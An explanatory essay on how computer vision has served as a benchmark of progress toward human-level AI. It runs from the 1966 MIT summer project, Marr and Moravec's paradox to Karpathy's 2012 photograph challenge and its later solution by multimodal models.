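# Computer Vision as a Benchmark of Progress Toward Human-Level AI

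## What computer vision is and why AI was measured by it

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds programs to draw conclusions about the world from images or video. These programs read postal codes on envelopes, check car parts for defects and help to steer vehicles. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have also used computer vision to gauge how far machines are from human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of mental work a person can do. Many of them thought that a computer able to understand a photograph as a person does would be close to human-level AI. Whether they were right depends a good deal on how one defines seeing.

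### From a grid of numbers to a scene

A digital camera records an image as a grid of numbers. Each cell, or pixel, holds the brightness of the light that fell on one small patch of the sensor, commonly on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. Colour takes three numbers per pixel, so a twelve-megapixel phone photograph contains about 36 million of them. Li and Krishna (2022) point out in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that these numbers carry no meaning for a computer beyond colours and illumination.

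Dudek's lecture slides *Computer Vision* show part of a grid of brightness values. One row begins 207, 200, 199, 194, 203, 126, 106, 91. The brightness drops by more than a third between the fifth number and the sixth. The row alone is not enough to tell whether this drop is the edge of an object, the edge of a shadow falling across a single object, or a stripe of dark paint.

Researchers ask programs to do tasks of widely varying ambition with these numbers. Suppose a photograph shows a man on a street crouching beside a locked bicycle with bolt cutters in his hand. The least ambitious task is to label the image by picking a word from a fixed list, here perhaps "bicycle". Researchers call this object recognition. Even this is hard, because pictures that need the same label may have hardly any numbers in common in their grids. In Li and Krishna's example, the program has to answer "dog" for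 both a chihuahua and a German shepherd, whether the dog is seen from the front or the side, running after a ball or standing still in a blue bandana.

In object detection, the program also has to locate each object in the street, usually by drawing a rectangle around it. Segmentation is a finer version that traces each object's outline pixel by pixel. Recovering depth means working out how far each visible point is from the camera, which gives the scene's three-dimensional layout. Scene interpretation, the most ambitious task, means working out what is happening, including causes, purposes, people's beliefs and what comes next. For example, the program might have to judge whether the man is stealing the bicycle or has lost his key, and whether the woman walking up behind him owns it. There is no fixed list of answers to choose from.

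That order reflects ambition, and progress has not followed it neatly. Szeliski (2022), in the widely used textbook *Computer Vision*, describes reliable techniques for building a 3D model of a place from thousands of overlapping photographs, but only "moderate success" at outlining the people and objects in a single photograph. He wrote that explaining an image with a two-year-old's grasp of detail and causality "remains elusive". His draft dates from September 2021, so this assessment does not cover today's multimodal models, the general-purpose AI models that take images as well as text.

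### Why seeing is an inverse problem

Computer graphics produces a picture from a scene. Given the shapes, the lamps and the position of the camera, physics determines the number in every pixel. Computer vision has to recover the scene from the picture, which makes it an inverse problem, one of inferring causes from effects. The university course slides *Vision* write g for the process that turns a world W into an image S. Graphics computes S = g(W), and the goal of vision is to compute W = g⁻¹(S). But many different worlds produce the same image, which the slides call "massive ambiguity", so g has no proper inverse.

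The simplest camera is enough to show it. In a pinhole camera, light enters a dark box through a tiny hole and lands on the back wall. The ray from a person's head and the ray from the feet cross at the hole, and they form two triangles of the same shape, one outside the box and one inside. The sides of such triangles stand in the same proportion, which gives the formula

image height = focal length × object height ÷ distance

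where the focal length is the distance from the hole to the back wall.

Suppose the focal length is 50 mm. An adult 1.8 m tall who stands 10 m away casts an image 50 × 1.8 ÷ 10 = 9 mm high. A child 0.9 m tall at 5 m also casts a 9 mm image, as do an 18 cm doll at 1 m and a 3.6 m statue at 20 m. The image height gives the ratio of an object's height to its distance, 0.18, but doesn't determine either one. The lecture notes *Introduction to Robotic Vision* (2025) call this "scale ambiguity". A sharper camera wouldn't resolve it, because it would only measure the same 9 mm more exactly.

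Choosing between the adult and the child therefore requires information from outside the measurement, and Bayes' rule is the usual way to include it. The probability of a scene given the image is proportional to how well the scene predicts the image, multiplied by how probable the scene was beforehand. The adult and the child predict the 9 mm equally well, so only the prior odds matter. Those odds favour the child in a school playground and the adult in an office car park. A programmer can write them in by hand, or a program can learn them from a large set of examples. Szeliski's book covers both methods.

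Real photographs contain clues besides height, but most of these also depend on prior knowledge. If someone holds the camera level, 1.5 m above flat ground, the same formula places the adult's feet 7.5 mm from the horizon line in the image and the child's feet 15 mm from it. That tells the two apart, provided the ground is flat and both are standing on it. Small children also have large heads for their bodies, which helps a viewer who already knows this. A second camera, a known distance to the side, instead supplies a new measurement. Methods that combine many overlapping photographs similarly benefit from extra views, which a single photograph lacks.

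Brightness poses the same problem. The light that reaches the camera from a surface depends on how much light falls on the surface and what share of it the surface reflects, so there is again one measurement for two unknowns. Szeliski reproduces a well-known illusion by Ted Adelson, a checkerboard with a shadow across it, in which a "black" square in the light and a "white" square in the shadow have exactly the same intensity. People see the first as dark and the second as pale because the visual system allows for the shadow. Humans face the inverse problem too, and they handle it by making assumptions that are nearly always good.

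### Turing's two starting points

Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. At the end of the paper, he asked which intellectual fields machines should take on first. He wrote that many people would favour a very abstract activity such as chess. The alternative was to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English the way a child learns it, from someone who points at things and names them. Turing did not know which approach was right and thought researchers should try both.

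Turing did not consider eyes indispensable, though. Earlier in the same discussion he suggested building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, and he allowed that such a machine might lack eyes. Helen Keller, deaf and blind from infancy, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Turing also guessed that most of the brain's storage goes to retaining visual impressions, and that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". His account complicates the use of vision as a yardstick, because a machine might pass for intelligent without sight even though sight takes up so much of the brain.

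### Why researchers treated vision as a yardstick

The most obvious reason to measure AI by vision is that nearly everyone can see without trying. Playing chess well, by contrast, takes years of study, and most people never learn to do it. Li and Krishna cite research in which people detected an animal within twenty milliseconds and could tell within three hundred milliseconds whether it was a tiger or a lamb. A machine that can't do what every sighted toddler can is clearly below human level, however well it plays chess.

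Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 that vision feels easy because most visual processing is unconscious. Proving a theorem feels difficult because the work is conscious. Yet abstract reasoning proved easier for computers than the perception and movement that small children manage, a reversal now known as Moravec's paradox. Early AI researchers had expected the opposite because they assumed that what feels easy to people would be easy for computers.

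The brain might be a better guide than the feeling of effort, and Malik himself appeals to the very large part of the cerebral cortex that serves vision. MIT News quotes the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur as saying that half of the human brain is devoted "directly or indirectly" to vision, a widely circulated figure. Direct estimates are lower. Van Essen (2003), in *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex*, mapped functions onto the right hemisphere of one human brain and found that predominantly visual cortex covers about 27% of the surface, against 8% for hearing, 7% for touch and other bodily sensation, and 7% for movement. He described the human assignments as provisional. His figure for the macaque monkey was 52%, which is much closer to Sur's "half" than the human figure is.

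Later work is consistent with this. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems*, put the human figure at 20 to 30%. Sereno, Sood and Huang (2022), in *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*, divided the human cortex that contains orderly maps of the senses and of movement into 117 regions and classed 57 of them as visual. That is about half the regions, but all 117 cover only 47% of the neocortex, so the visual ones cover less than that. Sur's "indirectly" allows a higher figure if one counts areas that only use visual information.

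Even at a quarter of the cortex, vision takes up more than three times the share for hearing. Hutmacher (2019), in *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision*, doubts that this makes vision the most complex sense. Areas thought to be visual also respond to other senses, and blind people use them to read Braille and to process sound. Complexity could also be measured by the number of receptor types, and people have two main classes of light receptor but several hundred kinds of smell receptor. The argument has a further gap when applied to AI, because cortical area reflects how sight evolved in animals that had to find food and move safely through trees. The effort needed to engineer vision could be quite different.

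Hutmacher also suggests that psychologists study vision so much partly because pictures are easy to get. An experimenter who tests memory for how everyday objects look can collect images with a search engine, while one who tests memory for how they feel has to find the objects. Easy access to pictures also helps people build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems and track progress. They gather photographs, pay people to label them, hide the labels from the program and count how often its answers match. They can also get a human baseline by showing the same photographs to a specified group of people. Li and Krishna put the human baseline for the ImageNet object recognition contest at about 95%.

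This works less well as the tasks grow more ambitious. A label can be checked against the correct one, and a depth estimate against a laser measurement, but two sensible people may explain the man with the bolt cutters differently without either being wrong.

Yet scene interpretation made vision look like a test of general intelligence. To judge what the man is doing, a viewer needs non-visual knowledge about locks, theft and lost keys. Malik holds that "perception blends into cognition" and that any line between them is artificial. He described seeing a Tesla's safety system respond wrongly to a skateboarder because skateboarders behave differently from pedestrians and the system could not predict what this one would do. He added that enough data on skateboarders could, in principle, solve the problem. If more examples can solve every such case, good vision may need a great deal of data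 but not much general intelligence. It may need both if the world keeps producing cases that no collection of examples has covered.

Programmers had a term for the more demanding view, "AI-complete", which describes a problem thought to be as hard as building human-level AI itself, so that solving it would require solving the rest of AI. The term was modeled on "NP-complete", which in the theory of computation describes a family of problems so closely linked that a fast method for any one would yield a fast method for all. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives "The Vision Problem", building a system that can see as well as a human, as its first example and natural language as its second. According to the entry, all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the problems seemed to require. The 2003 version of the entry is identical to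 the 1993 version except for the year.

The analogy is loose, because mathematicians have proofs that link the NP-complete problems to one another, and nobody had such a proof for vision. The label was based on a long run of failures and a plausible guess at their cause.

### Hard, useful and informative

Li and Krishna chose object recognition as a goal in the early 2000s for two reasons. The spread of digital cameras and the internet had created a demand for tools that could sort and search pictures, so a solution would be useful. People were also remarkably good at the task, which was a reason to think that solving it would reveal something about minds. Arguments for using vision to measure progress in AI often conflate these reasons with a third, that the problem is difficult, but a problem can have some of these features without the others. Weather forecasting, for example, is difficult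 and valuable, but hardly anyone treats the accuracy of a forecast as a measure of the computer's intelligence.

The difficulty of a visual task might be measured in years of research, or in the data and computing that a solution uses, and it depends heavily on the accuracy required. By Malik's rough estimate for many vision problems, half of a solution takes a minute, 90% a day and 99% five years, while 99.99% may not come in one's lifetime. He calls judging the whole problem by its easy beginning "the fallacy of the successful first step".

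A narrow skill can still be valuable. Post offices, for example, have paid for systems that read postal codes. Szeliski remarks that most industrial applications involve fairly specialised images and narrow domains, yet they are still important. The consequences of an error can also determine how accurate a system must be, and therefore how difficult it is to build. An image search that returns a few wrong pictures does no harm, as Malik notes, whereas a mistake by a car travelling at 60 miles per hour can kill somebody.

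Success on a test may be weak evidence of intelligence, because a program may have found a shortcut, a way of getting the right answer without the ability the test is supposed to measure. If every cow in a set of test photographs stands on grass, and no other animal does, a program that detects grass will score perfectly on cows. Even without a shortcut, success may not extend to other tasks. The usual example is chess, Turing's other starting point. The programs that first beat world champions could only play chess.

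## The 1966 summer project and the discovery that seeing is hard

On 7 July 1966 Seymour Papert, who led the artificial intelligence group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Marvin Minsky, gave the group's summer workers a plan for building "a significant part of a visual system". In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) explained that he chose the task partly because people could work on parts of it separately. He hoped the parts would together form a system complex enough to be "a real landmark" in pattern recognition.

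The programs would start by dividing a picture from the lab's electronic camera into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", a step Papert called figure-ground analysis. They would also describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects by matching these descriptions against a vocabulary of known things. In July the scenes would contain only balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background, with a single colour or texture on each face. In August the programs would move on to the same shapes with messier surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

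A tin can shows how Papert meant this to work. One program measures colour and texture at each point, and another groups neighbouring points with similar measurements into regions, in this case the can's side and its lid. Other programs trace the boundary of each region and cut it into segments. The lid's boundary is one smooth convex curve. The side's boundary has four segments: a straight line, a convex curve, a second straight line and a concave curve, with opposite segments parallel. A rule then matches that pattern to the word "cylinder".

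Papert assigned work to eleven people by name that summer. People usually tell a simpler story, in which Minsky gave the problem of vision to one student and expected a solution by the autumn. The xkcd comic *Tasks* has "a couple of undergrads", and Malik's interviewer on the Lex Fridman Podcast put the number at ten. The lone student may be based on Gerald Sussman, one of the eleven, an undergraduate who coordinated the meetings and worked on four of the project's ten parts.

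Minsky disputed the legend. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, a message to a university mailing list, recalls hearing him tell a class that the group had not been so naive, and that it had a specific early goal and put Sussman in charge to bring in a fresh perspective. The account is second-hand, and Minsky was defending his own laboratory, but Papert's text supports it, since recognizing bricks on a plain background is far short of vision in general. Still, the group badly misjudged the problem if it planned to move on to tools and cups by the end of August.

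### Toy blocks and Marr's three stages

Three years later the group was still working mostly on blocks. In their *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969) called most past attempts at computer analysis of scenes "rather fruitless". By then their own programs could recognise wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks, and learn to identify arrangements such as towers and bridges. The blocks could now overlap, which went beyond the July goal in some ways, but finding edges was "still a problem".

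Minsky and Papert's example was three dull white cubes under a single lamp. Brightness measurements along a few lines across the picture showed the outer edges of the cubes, but also a highlight, a crack between two cubes, a spot of dirt, two shadow boundaries and the reflection of one cube in the top of another. A program has to decide which of these changes are edges before it knows what objects are there. The usual program cleaned up the picture, found edges, grouped them into objects and named the objects, in that order, so mistakes in one step carried over to the next. Minsky and Papert wanted the later steps to correct the earlier ones. If half an outline suggests a cube, the program can predict where a missing edge should be and look there, which takes far less work than searching the whole picture.

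Keeping to blocks did bring some successes. Technology Review's *the tricky challenge of making machines that see* (1968) describes a computer with a camera and a mechanical arm that could find blocks on a table and stack them into a tower. David Marr, a neuroscientist who moved to the MIT laboratory in the 1970s, later credited the work on blocks with essentially solving the interpretation of line drawings of flat-faced solids (*The Philosophy and the Approach*, 1982). The researchers had hoped that the solutions would carry over to richer scenes, but they did not. Some of the techniques required every edge to be straight, and few everyday objects have only straight edges.

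In Marr's own theory, presented in *Representing Visual Information* (1977), vision starts from the image and builds three descriptions of the scene. The "primal sketch" records where brightness changes and how those changes are arranged. The "2½-D sketch" records each visible surface's distance and orientation relative to the viewer. The "3-D model" describes an object's shape independently of the viewer, so the description of a mug stays the same when someone turns its handle away.

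Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, explains how the first description finds edges. At a sharp edge, the rate at which brightness changes reaches a peak, so the change in that rate passes through zero. A row of pixels from Dudek's slides illustrates this: 207, 200, 199, 194, 203, 126, 106, 91. The differences between neighbours are −7, −1, −5, 9, −77, −20 and −15, and the differences between those are 6, −4, 14, −86, 57 and 5. The swing from −86 to 57 marks the big drop. The sign also changes three other times, on the nearly even stretch before the drop or at its start, but none of these changes marks a separate edge. Marr therefore blurred the image by several amounts before looking for zero crossings, since blurring suppresses small ripples in brightness.

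Minsky and Papert thought that even finding edges required knowledge of the objects likely to be present. Marr thought that the early stages of vision needed only general facts about the physical world, such as that it consists mostly of solid objects and that two of them cannot occupy the same place. Such facts reduce the number of scenes that could have produced a given image. Poggio admired the approach but acknowledged that nobody had yet explained any one part of human vision completely, from its purpose and procedure to the nerve cells that carry it out. Fourteen years later, *vision reanimated* (1995) observed that general-purpose vision had proved much harder than championship chess, and that researchers had not agreed on why.

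### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had worked on machine vision since the early 1970s, offered an explanation. His doctoral project was a rover that used a camera to avoid obstacles. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compares human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water reaches the lowlands first, but people live on the peaks and find it very hard to reach anywhere else.

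Moravec (1980) begins his explanation in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* with movement, arguing that an animal that travels meets many different situations and needs flexible ways to deal with them. No plant or stationary animal has eyes that form images. Good eyes and comparatively large brains appeared in the line that led to mammals, in birds, and separately in octopuses and squid, whose last common ancestor with humans was a worm-like creature with a few neurons. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus, after failing to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl, wraps its arms around the bowl and pulls out the cork.

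Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, because animals that were bad at finding food or noticing predators left fewer descendants. Moravec, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Moravec's paradox*, calls abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Evolution has had little time to make people good at it.

The effort a task takes a person is therefore a poor measure of the computing it needs. Moravec's best example, from his essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, is longhand arithmetic, in which a person with tens of billions of neurons struggles to handle a digit a second. He notes that the same brain, rewired as arithmetic circuits, would outcalculate early computers a millionfold. People are very weak competition for a computer at arithmetic but much stronger at vision, because their brains are built for seeing.

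The argument explains why people see well. It is less convincing as a measure of how hard sight is to engineer, because evolution is slow, often for reasons other than the difficulty of the problem. Measuring difficulty by elapsed time would imply that bacteria were harder to produce than eyes. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford and one of the founders of AI, wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that most of the two billion years of evolution apparently went into the lower levels of life, perhaps even into single cells without a nucleus.

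Malik's point about unconscious processing explains why researchers were surprised that vision was hard. Marr and Poggio both thought that human skill had misled researchers, and Poggio added that people cannot examine how they see by introspection. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Malik was forgiving of researchers in the 1960s, who expected every part of AI to be easy, but less forgiving of people who still make that mistake. Unconscious processing doesn't show that vision is hard, because a task could be unconscious and still simple. To show that, Malik needs his evidence from the cortex or Moravec's evolutionary story.

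### The retina as a measuring rod

In 1998, Moravec also tried to quantify this. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does a job that robot vision programs also do, so he used it to estimate how much computing power would match a given amount of brain tissue. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second.

About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

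1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the whole brain would then take

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

He extrapolated from the falling price of computers and expected home machines to reach that power before 2030. Malik thought in 2020 that the hardware might already be powerful enough, though it worked very differently from a brain and used far more energy.

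The multiplication is correct, but the factor of 100,000 is doubtful. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain only 30,000 times as large. Real retinas are also much bigger. An adult eyeball is about 24 mm across, so its surface is about 18 square centimetres, and the retina lines more than half of that. At Moravec's thickness, the brain is then roughly 3,000 times as large as the retina, which lowers the estimate to about 3 million MIPS.

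Anders Sandberg, replying in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), questioned whether the retina is typical of the brain, since it is a flat, highly specialised sheet while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to compare numbers of neurons, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. But he gives the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which lowers the estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. Moravec defended using volume, arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one, and admitted that the retina could be either more or less efficient than average brain tissue.

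The answer depends heavily on the method, as shown by the successive estimates in Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) and another estimate by Sandberg.

| Estimate | Method | Whole brain, in MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Counting switching operations in the brain | 1 million |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10 million |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 100 million |
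| Sandberg, 1998 | Counting signals between groups of cells in the cortex | 10 billion |

Moravec thought chess supported his figure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would need a computer running at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but nobody had measured that efficiency. Sandberg's higher figure implies an efficiency of one in three thousand, which sounds no less plausible for an organ that evolved to do other things. With the size of the retina corrected in Moravec's calculation, Kasparov would need an efficiency close to 100%, which is hard to believe and suggests that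 another step in the calculation is also wrong.

Even a correct figure would give only the amount of computing needed, not a way to program it. McCarthy had made this point in 1976, writing that existing ideas might not yield human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power, while existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. He also suggested a test. If speed were all that was missing, somebody should be able to show a program that saw properly but very slowly. By Moravec's own estimate, a computer of the day could fully process a picture of a million points in 160,000 seconds, about 44 hours.

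Moravec partly answered this in 1998. Some programs did work this way, picking objects out of clutter in about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine. Anything much more elaborate was impractical, he wrote, because "research careers are too short". A researcher who waits two days for each result can't try many ideas, so slow computers also delay the discovery of better methods. Malik gives a similar account of vision research from the 1970s to the 1990s. To save memory, researchers kept only the edges in an image, and they studied single pictures because their machines couldn't handle video.

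### Hard with which tools?

Perhaps vision was hard for researchers only because they lacked the right machines. Programmers debated this in a December 2012 Hacker News discussion of *Moravec's paradox*. One argued that computers do well at logical problems because engineers designed them around logic. The commenter suggested that the shortest program that recognises handwritten characters might be simpler than the shortest one that plays good chess, even if people took longer to find it. The same commenter had trained small neural networks, programs that learn from examples, and they picked up handwriting reasonably well but could not learn even the rules of chess.

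Others replied that people had been looking for better tools for decades, "trying, and failing, and failing," while programs for reasoning kept improving. One wrote that the ease of crossing the Atlantic now does not mean it was easy 500 years ago. A defender of the original objection conceded that a problem is probably hard if many smart people have failed to solve it, though their failure doesn't guarantee that it is.

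That concession seems right, but the two sides were partly talking about different things. Decades of failure are good evidence that a method is hard to find, but much weaker evidence about how complicated it will be once someone finds it. The failures also count for less if Moravec is right about the hardware, because then most of the researchers who failed could not have succeeded. He says that AI researchers worked with about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, a thousandth of what he thought a single retina required. The contrast between the success of chess and the failure of vision therefore partly reflects a difference in computing power. Computer companies lent chess projects their fastest machines for the publicity, and Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a computer thousands of times as powerful as those available to most AI projects in 1998.

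Arthur Samuel's checkers program is a fairer comparison. It was written for an IBM 704 with less than 1 MIPS, and it beat a Connecticut champion. With roughly similar computing power, the MIT group struggled to find the edges of white cubes. One reason is the amount of data. A checkers position has only 32 squares, while eyes and ears take in megabytes every second, as Moravec points out in *ripples and puddles*. He thought it "preposterous" to blame only a missing idea when the raw input was enough to overwhelm the computer. Better methods can reduce the computation each pixel needs, but a program still has to start from the pixels to understand a photograph.

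## The 2012 photograph argument: interpreting a scene as a test of AI

To understand a photograph, people use a great deal of knowledge that its pixels do not contain. In October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision at Stanford, used this fact to argue that AI had hardly begun. *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) lists what a viewer has to work out to laugh at one funny photograph and concludes that "we are very, very far and this depresses me."

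The White House photographer Pete Souza took the picture in August 2010 in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas. Marvin Nicholson, the president's trip director, is weighing himself. Barack Obama stands behind him with a foot on the back of the scale, and several other men are laughing. In his caption, reproduced in Reading the Pictures' *Anticipating a Conversation with Pete Souza at Photoville* (2017), Souza wrote that Nicholson kept sliding the scale's lever and that "Everyone but Marvin was in on the joke."

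### What a viewer has to work out

*Selective Vision is the Challenge for Visual Reasoning* (2024), a benchmark of pictures that make an argument, separates visual premises, which the picture shows, from commonsense premises, which most people know but the picture does not show. A viewer needs both to reach a conclusion. The ten steps in Karpathy's list divide between the two roughly as follows.

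| What the viewer concludes | What the picture supplies | What the viewer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are in a hallway | Figures and an interior | What hallways look like |
| Some of the people are reflections | The same figures from other angles | How mirrors work |
| One man is Barack Obama | A few pixels of face, a suit | What he looks like and who surrounds him |
| Another man is standing on a scale | A few white pixels, a posture | How people weigh themselves |
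| Obama's foot is on the scale | A shoe near the scale in a flat image | The layout of the scene in depth |
| The scale will show too much | Obama's lean | A scale measures the force on it |
| The man being weighed doesn't know | The direction he faces | People can't see behind them |
| He is about to be confused | Nothing directly | People know, and worry about, their weight |
| The others are laughing at that | Their faces | People enjoy a trick when they know more than its victim |
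| It is funnier because he is president | Nothing beyond his identity | How presidents usually behave |

Mirrors come early in the list because they make simple counting unreliable. The scene has three, and a program that finds people by their shape will also find their reflections. The viewer discounts the reflections by noticing that one figure repeats another from a different angle.

Other photographs can give a program the knowledge it needs to recognise Obama. Karpathy remarks that Obama's suit helps, as do the suits around him. Facebook researchers later wrote a program, PIPER, that uses such clues, including how a person's head and shoulders look from the back. Given one picture of a person, it identified them in other pictures 83% of the time, according to Communications of the ACM, even though some of the faces were hidden.

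The scale is harder to find because it takes up very few pixels and blends into the background. Karpathy thinks the viewer infers it from the way Nicholson is standing. The foot raises the inverse problem again, because the shoe would also appear next to the scale in the flat image if it were on the floor a little way behind. Karpathy points out that "on top of the scale" is already a statement about the three-dimensional scene. The laughter probably helps the viewer decide where the foot is, since people would have no reason to laugh if it were on the floor. A late step in the list therefore supports an early one, much as Minsky and Papert had wanted their programs to use a half-recognised cube to find its missing edge.

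If Nicholson weighs 90 kg and Obama presses down with the weight of another 5 kg, the scale has to balance 95 kg. Karpathy writes as if Nicholson were only reading a number, but the lever in Souza's caption suggests a scale on which the user slides a weight along a bar until it balances. Nicholson would then have to push the weight further than usual. The joke works with either kind of scale, though a viewer who has only used a bathroom scale would miss this detail.

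The last four steps concern minds. Nicholson believes the scale is weighing only him. The onlookers know he believes this, and they are laughing at what he will think in a few seconds. Karpathy calls this reasoning about people's views of other people's minds "frighteningly meta". A program might work out what someone can see, which is the simplest part, but fail at the rest. *Vision Models at the Frontier* describes informal tests of an early vision model with pictures of a character behind a barrier. In the model's answers, the character could see a person on the other side if the barrier was low, but not if it was tall. These tests covered only lines of sight, and the account gives no scores.

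Karpathy also made a mistake in the first item on his list, where he calls the setting a "hallway". According to the captions, the men are in a locker room. The error doesn't affect the joke, but it matters if the picture is used as a test, because the correct answer would depend on whether the examiner used Karpathy's list or the captions as the answer key.

Other disagreements have no caption to settle them. Michael Shaw, who wrote the Reading the Pictures article, sees the photograph as acting out the idiom "a thumb on the scale" and as a hint that Obama is a competitor not to be underestimated. Karpathy mentions neither interpretation. Shaw also discusses a picture Souza took at a budget meeting in January 2009. Some viewers saw a president reflecting on a crisis, while others saw one who could not cope. Obama's opponents used such pictures in attack ads.

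### From one joke to the state of AI

Karpathy used the list to argue that understanding the photograph takes knowledge of space, physics and people, nearly all of which comes from outside the picture. The contests of 2012 tested much less. ImageNet, in the form he describes, required only labels, and the rival Pascal VOC contest also required boxes around objects. Researchers were working on posture and actions as well, but he found these efforts "specific, disconnected", and only half working. In his view, nobody knew how to write a program that would combine such inferences, or even how to collect data on things like how a scale works. He concluded that AI was very far from seeing as people do.

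The first step is hard to dispute if read as a claim about what a full explanation of the joke contains. Karpathy also says that a viewer uses all of this within half a second, but he gives no measurement. The list may describe how a person would justify laughing more than what happens in the brain before they laugh. As Malik said, people have little access to how they see. A machine might also reach the same explanation in a different way.

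The description of the contests is fair too, but it supports the conclusion only if labels, boxes and postures are stages on the way to understanding, so that a field still struggling with the first stage would have a long way to go. Later models did not develop in that order, and a program can apparently discuss a scene quite well before it can measure it well. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* tested GPT-4o and other multimodal models on standard vision tasks, including labelling, detection and depth. They trailed specialist models, which are built or trained for one such task, and did better on tasks about meaning than on tasks about geometry.

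The step of the argument about data has held up least well. Karpathy disagreed with people who said that AI needed only a clever learning algorithm and far more images, video and "maybe text". He thought crucial pieces were missing and suspected that a computer would need a body and years of experience of the world. But much of the knowledge in the right-hand column of the table is available in writing. People have written about how scales work, that mirrors reverse things, and that many adults would rather not know their weight.

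*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, showed how a vision program could use that knowledge. The team took a language model trained on a large body of text and a vision model trained to match pictures with descriptions. They froze both to preserve what the models had learned, and trained new parts to connect them. The vision model turns a picture into a grid of features, a connecting module condenses the grid into 64 items, and extra layers inside the language model use those items to help predict each word of its answer.

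The program multiplies the output of each extra layer by tanh(α), where α starts at 0. Because tanh(0) = 0, the combined system at first behaves exactly like the language model alone, and it learns to use the picture only as α moves away from zero. Nobody labelled the training material for this purpose; it came from the web and included text and images from about 43 million pages, 1.8 billion images with short descriptions, and 27 million short videos.

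One of the team's experiments shows how much the training text mattered. They rebuilt a small version of Flamingo with a language model trained on a smaller, less carefully filtered collection of text, and kept the images the same. Its score on questions about images fell from 55.8 to 47.1, a drop of about 16%, while its score for describing images fell by only 6%. Karpathy was right that pixels are the tip of the iceberg, but a good part of the other knowledge needed to interpret an image turned out to be available from text.

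### What later models made of the photograph

In May 2022 Roman Ring, one of Flamingo's developers, posted a conversation in which the model answered questions about this photograph. The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT* reports that Karpathy called it "not exactly convincing, but cute." He objected that some answers were wrong or imprecise and that the questions steered the model heavily. The second objection is serious because someone who asks what effect a foot on the scale will have has already found the foot and the scale, and has hinted that the effect matters. Still, Karpathy thought the system was "clearly on track to" get the joke.

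When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Karpathy, who worked there at the time, wrote on Twitter that the model solved the problem he had posed with the photograph in 2012. He added that he feared his original post, or something derived from it, was in the training data.

The fear was reasonable, because explanations of this joke had been on the web for years. A caption in The Next Web's *President Obama is a prankster*, published on 25 August 2010, said that Obama was pranking Nicholson by placing a toe on the scale. Beale's caption in *Prankster of The United States* adds that Nicholson was unaware of it. Souza's own caption covers the scale, the foot, the aide's ignorance and the reason for the laughter, and Karpathy's post explains the mirrors, the physics and the worry about weight. A 2023 Yale lecture, *Flamingo* (Azerbayev, 2023), presents the picture as "Andrej Karpathy's CV Challenge",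 and *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) returned to it twelve years after the post.

A model trained on all this would only need to recognise the photograph, which is fairly ordinary object recognition, and repeat what people say about it. A correct explanation doesn't rule this out, so the photograph now provides very little evidence about whether a model can interpret a scene. An edited version would be a better test. If Obama's foot were on the floor, or if Nicholson were looking down at it, the well-known explanation would be wrong, and a model would have to examine the picture to notice.

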